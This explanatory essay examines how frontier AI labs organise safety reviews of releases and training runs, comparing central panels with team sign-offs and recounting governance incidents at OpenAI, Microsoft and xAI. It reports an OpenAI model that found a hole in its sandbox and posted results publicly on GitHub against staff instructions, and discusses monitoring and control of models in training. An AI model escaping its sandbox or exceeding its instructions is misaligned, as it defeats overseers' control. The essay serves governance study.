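# Central and distributed safety review of AI model releases and risky research

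## What a safety review decides and how it can be organised

A safety review is the process of examining an AI model or a planned experiment for danger and deciding whether the work may go ahead. The dangers range from help with weapons and cyberattacks to a model that acts against its operators' instructions. The companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier labs, do most of this reviewing themselves, largely under policies they wrote. The decisions are contentious inside the labs too. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at two leading labs feared some of their employers' unreleased models were too dangerous to release.

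A lab can give approval power to one central panel, leave it with the teams that built the system, or divide it between them. Judging which arrangement catches more real failures requires knowing what the reviewers are approving, what power each has, and what happens when they make mistakes.

### From training to release

An imaginary model called Heron begins as a training run, a long computation in which developers adjust the model's numerical weights. They train it first on text and later by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each. Somebody has to decide whether to start the run and how large to make it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in August 2026 the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while staff tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards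 on smaller runs.

Somebody can also stop a training run after it has started. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to carry out light, often automated evaluations at trigger points along the way, which they may define by elapsed time, computing power or stage of development. They also promise a full risk assessment at least once before the model goes on the market. OpenAI made this kind of decision when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety.

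Some tests on Heron are themselves risky. To learn how much the model could help an attacker, testers need a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, provides for building one. Someone should approve making that version and decide who may use it.

Internal deployment comes next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to let staff work with a new model as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. In 2026, it added a 24-hour testing window before the internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview. During the window, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in the internal tools that let it take actions on its own.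 Research leadership reviewed the findings before lifting the restrictions.

Heron might never leave this stage. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may only ever use a model in-house. The decision to use it internally then matters more than its low profile suggests. Public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix visible problems in a released model, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no external accountability for internal use.

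If Heron is released, the release may be limited at first. According to an account quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview within the company and then to a small set of outside users. General release comes next, and reviewers can do more than approve or refuse it. Under OpenAI's framework, they can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. Anthropic later released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted.

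Heron needs another safety review after release if the lab lets customers retrain it on their own data or adds a major feature, because the old evidence may no longer apply. Publishing the weights is the extreme case, because outsiders then hold copies that the lab cannot recall. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor.

### Producing evidence, advising, deciding, stopping

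At every one of these points people do four different jobs, and the phrase "safety approved it" blurs them.

Some people in a review produce the evidence by running tests and writing up the results. Their choices limit everyone after them, since a panel cannot weigh results from a test that nobody ran. In the Mythos Preview window, specialists in alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel and condensed the results into a single recommendation.

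Other bodies only advise. They review the evidence and recommend a course of action, but the work can proceed against their advice. OpenAI's framework states that its leadership may decide without the internal advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". Outsiders can easily assume that such a body has a veto.

The decision owner is the one named person accountable for the decision to go ahead. A sign-off is a recorded approval required before the work may proceed. A lab may require five sign-offs and still have no decision owner, if each person who signs can say that the other four were responsible.

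Stop authority is the power to halt a release, a training run or an experiment without first asking permission. The US offshore oil and gas industry separates it from the power to decide. *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), a rule from the federal offshore safety regulator BSEE, introduced "stop work authority" and "ultimate work authority". The eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, lists them as separate parts of an operator's safety programme. CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* reproduces wording that lets all personnel, without fear of reprisal, stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The training provider OSHAcademy explains that work resumes when the person with ultimate work authority determines that the danger is absent or has passed.

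OpenAI has since built something similar into training. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Auditing is separate from all four jobs. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for a unit that tells the board whether the company's risk management works, which is a different task from managing any particular risk. The EU code also separates assurance from day-to-day ownership of risk.

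### Three arrangements, and two separate questions

In central review, one body for the whole lab examines a release or experiment and approves it or advises on it. In distributed review, the teams that build or own a system, or specialist reviewers placed among them, approve it. Tiered review combines the two. Teams approve routine cases under common rules and send predefined types of cases to a central panel.

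The longest record of panel review comes from research on people. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it starts. HealthInfoLaw's summary of the Common Rule, a federal policy, defines a human subject as someone from whom a researcher obtains data by intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. An IRB can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. The drug regulator's version of the rules, in the eCFR, requires a majority of members to attend a full review, including at least one whose main concerns are outside science, and a majority of those present to vote in favour. The board must give its decision in writing, with reasons if it refuses, and the investigator may reply. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires continuing review of studies that went to the full board,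 at intervals that depend on the risk.

An IRB can count as central or local, depending on whether the research covers one hospital or many. Within a single hospital, its board is the central panel. A trial at forty hospitals may need approval from forty local boards, unless a single IRB reviews the study for every site. Researchers do not approve their own work under either arrangement, so the history of IRBs is good evidence for comparing local panels with central ones, but weaker evidence for comparing panels with teams that review themselves.

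IRBs also show that where the reviewers sit and how many of them must agree are independent questions. For some studies, and for minor changes to approved ones, the chair or one experienced member can do the review alone, according to MTSU's *Institutional Review Board (Cayuse Era)*, guidance from Middle Tennessee State University. The board is the same and the number of approvals has dropped to one. A lab can vary the two things just as freely:

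| | One approval is enough | Several people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers sit in a central body** | One designated panel member signs off | A majority of the panel, or every member, must approve |
| **Reviewers sit in the teams** | The team's safety lead signs off | Two reviewers in the team, or the leads of two teams, must both sign off |

The table's rows differ in what the reviewers know and whom they answer to, and its columns differ in how many people would have to approve a dangerous proposal for it to go ahead. Reforms tend to change both at once. For example, a lab that adds a central panel to its existing team sign-offs changes where review happens and also increases the number of approvals required. If fewer failures then get through, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

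The rules for approval and refusal can also differ. A lone IRB reviewer may approve a study or require changes, but rejecting it requires the full procedure under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020). Offshore, any worker can stop work, but only one person can allow it to resume. The IRB rule protects researchers from a single overcautious reviewer, while the offshore rule protects workers from a single overconfident manager. A lab that copies either rule should first work out which of those mistakes would do it more harm.

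### Misses, false alarms and delay

A miss is a dangerous release or experiment the review lets through. A false alarm is a safe one the review blocks or holds up. Delay is the time every proposal spends waiting, even if it passes.

The three conflict with one another. Limiting the review of Mythos Preview to 24 hours kept the delay short, and the assessment found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic thought the review missed them partly because the deadline drew attention to the most blatant failures, and partly because the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work. It still judged the exercise worth repeating. More days and more testers might have found more, but would have meant a longer wait and wider exposure to an unexamined model.

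Delay can reduce safety as well as cost money. When OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems in August 2026, many workloads involving its Astra model stayed paused until staff could move them to the new environments. These included safety and alignment work, which OpenAI moved first. A slow review also delays fixes for faults in models that have already been released.

The number of releases a review blocks is a poor measure of how well it works. Suppose that five of 100 proposed releases are dangerous. One panel blocks 20 releases, including two of the dangerous ones, so it misses three and wrongly blocks 18. Another panel blocks four, all dangerous, so it misses one and wrongly blocks none. The first panel performs worse, although it blocks five times as many releases. The count also falls when a review is working well, because teams that expect hard questions fix problems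 before they apply, and it omits releases that reviewers approved with conditions. In addition, usually no one learns whether a blocked model would have done harm.

### The case for a central panel and the case for the teams

The first argument for a central panel is that reviewers with no stake in a launch have less reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably than a manager whose product is due next week. The EU code applies this reasoning to larger companies, where the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A panel can also apply the same standard to every team. If thirty teams each decide what counts as acceptable, the lab's standard is in practice that of the most lenient team.

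A panel can also look at the whole system. The danger in Heron may come from a combination of individually reasonable decisions, such as one team approving a model, another connecting a tool and a third granting a network permission. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Gaps between workloads are hard to see for a team that works on only one of them.

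A panel that is independent of the teams it reviews may still be under senior management's influence. Schuett warns that senior management can capture an internal audit function, and the same could happen to a panel whose members the chief executive appoints.

The first argument for review within teams is that they know the work best. The people who trained Heron know which test they rushed and which odd result they never explained, and a summary for a panel would leave out most of that. They are also there months before release, when changing course is easier, and they can act within minutes. A lab can keep people from reviewing their own work by placing specialists in each team and having them check one another. *Who Can Say No?* argues for a similar arrangement across the AI industry, in which several partly independent centres each hold some power and watch the others.

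Experience supports this side. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for long periods. Staff told the model to post some results only to Slack, the office messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed failures of this kind, which were found during limited, monitored use inside the company. OpenAI then paused access, turned the failures into new tests and rebuilt the safeguards before letting staff use the model again. In both this case and that of Mythos Preview, people and monitors close to a working model found problems that a formal check beforehand had missed. The two cases are evidence for monitoring a system closely and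 letting the people who monitor it stop it, but they don't settle whether those people should also hold the sign-off.

Development teams may be more cautious than central reviewers, contrary to the usual assumption. The employees in Mills's report were more worried than their companies' release plans would suggest. Where that is so, a central panel that answers to management could approve a release that the developers would have held back.

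Tiered review is meant to let teams approve ordinary changes quickly while a panel with more distance from the work reviews the dangerous ones. Its weak point is that teams can sort cases wrongly. If a team classes a dangerous case as routine, it in effect approves the case itself, and the panel never learns of it.

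## Who approves releases at the leading labs now

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on releasing a frontier model, and Anthropic's chief executive shares that decision with a safety officer. At both companies, panels, boards and outside experts mostly advise before the decision or examine it afterwards. Google divides approval among several forums. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have published much less about who approves their releases.

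### OpenAI: a panel advises and the chief executive decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a release needs review if it could plausibly reach a danger level that earlier safeguards work does not cover. This includes every frontier model meant for outside users, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only staff will use them, and large changes to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. A compressed copy of a model that stayed below the danger levels ordinarily needs no new safeguards. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies. The teams therefore don't make all of these decisions themselves, but the group can rule only on cases that somebody brings to it.

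The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research itself. A model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human help when connected to the right equipment. High models need safeguards against severe harm before release, while Critical models need them even during development.

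Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, falls within the framework's scope. Staff first run automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. These measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, such as skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that Heron may have crossed a capability level. It treats the result as a lower bound on Heron's ability, because users often get more out of a model than its testers did.

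Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how the Safety Advisory Group interprets them. If Heron scored below the preset marks, the group may clear it without further study. If a score is above a mark, the group also weighs how sound the tests were. It can then conclude that Heron has crossed the level or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, or an assessment by an outside organisation.

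If Heron has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways Heron could cause severe harm, matches each with a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It is supposed to keep any further demands as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

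The group also considers what other companies have released, since Heron adds less danger if a similar model is already on sale. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change will not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

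Every recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive or a designee, who makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk, so OpenAI does have a decision owner. But the group has limited independence, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. A member who wants a second term therefore depends on the people whose launches the group reviews. Leadership also picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs and can settle a split among the members.

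The board of directors has the last opportunity to intervene. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. However, a release does not have to wait for the board to act. The board can still cut off access after launch if Heron runs on OpenAI's own servers, but it cannot recall the weights once the company has published them.

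Employees provide a smaller check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework.

### OpenAI's procedure is changing

The steps above come from the April 2025 version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI announced the rewrite after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and after early evidence that Astra, another model in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

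The main gap was that a procedure built around release does little to address a model that can do damage while it is still in training. OpenAI promised that the revised framework would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run may continue. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how risky something is, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

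By November, OpenAI was describing its safeguards stage by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* covers containment in sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after external release. Someone must be responsible for a decision at each stage. The 2025 procedure says who makes the go/no-go decision on deployment, but a list of safeguards does not establish who decides at the earlier stages.

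The people who produce the evidence may have changed too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. The Safety Advisory Group works from reports that others write, so if the specialists now work in several departments, the group may find it harder to tell whether anyone has examined the whole model.

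### Anthropic: two people approve

Anthropic assesses risk both on a regular schedule and at individual launches. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. A model released between reports does not need a full report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it if it is significantly more capable than any model whose main risks the company has publicly analysed. For an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of the kinds above, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic making that determination.

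Anthropic's own experts write the Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment as well. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two people together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

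Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates what the people approving releases must judge. Its case on misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the company has considered the threats that matter. The report also includes a section on its limitations and Claude's review of the risk assessment. An AI reviewer may well find flaws in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence that models like it can be trusted.

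The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually broad role. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for safety work, interprets the policy and helps propose changes to it. The officer also receives reports of possible breaches, although staff can choose another recipient, and reports about the officer must go to a board member. Concentrating these tasks in one person makes it clear who is responsible, but the person who approves a release may also have decided what the rules require of it.

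The policy also does not specify what happens when the chief executive and the officer disagree. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive's decision prevails. Outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applies until a disagreement becomes public.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee the pair. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and have the power to appoint board members. Normally the board and the Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism promptly after approval. They must approve the report themselves when a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose so much. For example, if Heron could help people carry out cyberattacks but a rival already sold a model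 almost as good at it, Anthropic's executives would need the consent of both the board and the Trust to release Heron mainly on that ground.

The rule covers the argument that a company under competitive pressure will find most tempting. It has the same weakness as tiered review, because somebody must first decide that marginal risk is playing a major part, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. If the executives present a competitive argument as one about benefits, the extra approvals may never be required.

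Outside reviewers have gained a larger role. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). A review is compulsory when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's income should not depend wholly on companies like it. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their criticism can arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

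Outsiders may also get involved earlier as embedded evaluators, who have access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with such evaluators. They can see how staff produce the evidence, not just what staff include in a finished report.

### From fixed limits to judgement

The standard that Anthropic's approvers apply has loosened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and required protections for each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide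 standard if its rivals do not.

Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful company may not make the world safer. If the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. This argument is persuasive if rivals are close behind and less careful. But every lab can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none will stop. Anthropic responds by promising that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

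The change means that the people who approve releases do less checking against a list and more weighing of risks against benefits. The old limits also required judgement. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Still, a fixed threshold forces an executive to defend a specific factual claim, which is easier to disprove than a claim that the benefits outweigh the risks.

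A lab can also use its discretion to be cautious. In April, Anthropic made explicit that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development.

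### Google and the other large developers

At Google, one Launch Review forum approves models, while applications built on those models go through a shared launch system, reviews by experts in particular risks, and their own forums. Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, if a model reaches a critical level of capability, a corporate governance body must also find its safety case adequate before general release.

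This procedure is the closest to tiered review among the leading labs. A central forum reviews the model once, and people who know a product's users review each application. Reviewers are most likely to miss problems that involve both the model and the application. The forum that approved Heron as a chatbot may never have considered what Heron could do with control of a web browser, and the forum for the browser product may assume that the first forum has already dealt with the model's dangers.

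In August 2026, Quartz reported that Google had moved its responsibility team, which has an advisory role, out of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. The move distances the team from the laboratory's launch schedule, but the team may also hear about problems later. Which effect is larger will depend on whether the team keeps early access to unreleased models and to the people training them.

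Under the frameworks they published in 2025, senior managers at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon decide whether to release a model. Microsoft's staff document a model's dangerous abilities before and after safeguards are applied and recommend whether to deploy it. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft has also run a joint review board with OpenAI. At Meta, research and product teams review the remaining risk, joined where necessary by reviewers from several disciplines. A leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model.

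Amazon's evaluators report any model that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice president of the team that developed it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before release. Including people who aren't responsible for launching the model makes the finding harder to suppress.

The framework that xAI (now part of SpaceX) published in August 2025 relies more on individuals. It provides for "risk owners", each responsible for reducing particular risks, and describes no central panel that approves a release. This gives each owner a reason to watch their assigned risks, but a risk that falls between two owners' areas may have nobody watching it.

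### The labs compared

| Lab | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule or withhold consent | What may go ahead without the full central review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board can reverse a decision | Releases outside the framework's scope; the advisory group settles doubtful cases |
| **Anthropic** | Internal experts and critics, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must consent if marginal risk plays a major part | No class of release reserved for teams; smaller releases need no new Risk Report |
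| **Google** | Expert risk reviewers | Launch Review for models; separate forums for applications | No specific body named | Applications, through their own forums |
| **Microsoft** | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | General board oversight | Models that show no early sign of high-risk abilities skip the deeper assessment |
| **Meta** | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | No specific body named | No class named |
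| **Amazon** | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | No specific body named | Models below the critical thresholds use the ordinary launch process |
| **xAI** | No panel named | Risk owners handle particular risks; no release panel named | No specific body named | No class named |

The final column is the least certain, because the frameworks cover severe risks and seldom describe ordinary launches. A model outside the scope of OpenAI's framework may still go through legal, security and product reviews, but the advisory group does not have to review it.

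Most of these arrangements centralise advice and leave the decision with management. OpenAI's safety panel cannot block a release, and at Anthropic the nearest equivalent to a veto is the consent of the board and the Trust in marginal-risk cases. Executives may well follow the advice almost every time, but the published rules do not require them to.

### What the law requires

These documents began as voluntary promises. GovAI notes that such frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Both American laws largely let a lab design its own review, then require the lab to publish and follow that design.

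SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train models above a set amount of computing power and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure this happens. These companies must also give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must keep officers and directors informed of the reports. A company can meet these requirements whether a panel, a single executive or a chain of team leaders approves its releases. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

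New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Amendments brought the Act close to California's law, and like that law it requires developers to describe their internal governance but does not specify who must approve a release.

The EU code of practice is more specific about roles. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, owning them, monitoring them and providing assurance that they are managed properly. Oversight belongs with a committee of the board or a suitable independent body. Ownership can belong to executives such as the head of research or the head of product. Executives who own the risks may also run the business, but the executive who monitors the risks must not. The code therefore allows a chief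 executive to have the final say over releases. The code binds only its signatories. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns these duties within the company's existing structure. OpenAI OpCo, an American company, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the EU code, and its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. For the details of deployment decisions, the document refers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not specify whether the Irish directors could stop a release in Europe that the chief executive had approved.

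The legal document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal document includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The Safety Advisory Group informs decisions under both documents, so its members have to assess the same model against two standards.

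OpenAI's legal document requires the company to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding. This requirement would be useful anywhere. If Heron is safe only because it cannot browse the web unsupervised, a later team can see from the record that adding a browser means reassessing the risk.

Amodei wants legislation to go further. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators would change internal review most directly, because a company could no longer control everything outsiders learn about a model before release.

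### How outsiders rate the labs

Two organisations have published broad comparisons of the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, produces the AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts assigns letter grades in several areas, including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received an overall C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta and xAI were in the D range. The grades depend on the experts' judgement, and a company can earn more credit by answering the questionnaire.

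In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores do not just reflect a few careless labs. The method is easier to repeat than a panel's grading, but it favours companies that write more down.

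Both ratings predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's current revision, so they are a poor guide to how the current procedures compare. They also mostly measure what companies disclose, so SaferAI would give OpenAI's framework the same marks regardless of how often the chief executive followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

Checks on what companies do are narrower. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that one set of evaluations had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The current policy adds a third-party review about once a year. The reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

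## AI releases that went wrong and what the review had seen

Releases that went wrong offer evidence of whether a lab's decisions were sound, because lawsuits, leaks and the labs' own apologies have revealed some of what people inside knew before launch. In each case, it matters who knew what beforehand, who could have stopped the release, and whether organizing the review differently would have changed the result.

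The failures fall into four kinds, and one release can involve more than one of them. The first is a bypass, in which someone releases a system without the required approval. In the second, the review takes place, but nobody has gathered the evidence that would expose the fault. In the third, people see a warning and the decision-maker goes ahead anyway. In the fourth, every reviewer has the dangerous material available and approves it. These kinds need different remedies. For example, adding members to a panel doesn't help when a team never goes to the panel.

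### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any regulation required one. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or later use in other products. The reviewers' job included finding out what the model could do. The companies put several frontier models through the process, including GPT-4.

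In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman allowed Microsoft to run it.

The remedy depends on which of those versions is true. If Microsoft acted alone, OpenAI needed a technical lock to stop a partner giving users the model before the joint board had recorded its approval. If Altman agreed to the test, a lock would have achieved little, because he was the one bypassing the board and he could have opened it. OpenAI's directors would then have needed a source of information other than Altman.

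In February 2023, Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, to a limited set of users. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him. Users in India seem to have met disturbing behaviour earlier. On 23 November 2022, one of them complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). The forum post does not prove which model wrote that reply, or that anyone with power over the launch read the complaint. Still, Microsoft had run a trial with real users, and the complaint was on its public forum almost three months before Roose's conversation. Semafor criticised the company for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.

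The joint board might not have stopped the trial. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Helen Toner, an OpenAI director at the time, later compared making AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A panel with slapdash methods could easily have approved a small trial abroad, but it would at least have known about it and could have asked for the results before Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely.

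### Disputes over what the joint board had approved

The directors had a related problem with approvals that the joint board did give. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Toner later learned it had approved only one. OpenAI had a central panel, but the directors relied on the chief executive's summary of its decisions. If the joint board had sent them each decision in writing, as an IRB must do for the investigator, they could have checked his summary against the decisions immediately.

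GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, also nearly bypassed the safety board, if Mira Murati's account is right. Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the release, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the court played the recording at the trial in 2026. According to AI Directory, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go to the board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board.

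Musk's lawyer gave the court a different version, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The blogger thezvi also says the model was released without going to the board, but considers that choice defensible in itself. The jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Its verdict does not settle whether the lawyer was right about the release, because Musk had sued on the grounds that OpenAI improperly became a for-profit company (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

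Sworn testimony from the executive who says she arranged the review is better evidence of whether it took place than an opposing lawyer's contention. If her account is right, the safeguard was her decision to check Altman's claim with the lawyer he had cited. She might not have checked, and a less senior employee might have been afraid to. A rule requiring a written decision from the board itself for any exemption would have made the check automatic.

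The India test was among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The following year, Altman announced that he would lead a new safety board. A few months later, Fortune (2024) reported, the company replaced it with a committee that did not include him. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The change let directors question launches without Altman in the chair, but it didn't by itself prevent anyone from giving users a model that the committee had never heard about.

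### Changes to Grok's instructions

The company xAI had a simpler kind of bypass twice in three months. Its chatbot, Grok, works under a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions for how the model should behave in every conversation. Changing the prompt doesn't require retraining the model, so within minutes one employee can alter the answers that all users receive.

In February 2025, someone added an instruction to the prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He blamed a recruit from OpenAI who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Users could read the prompt, and xAI reversed the change after they pointed it out.

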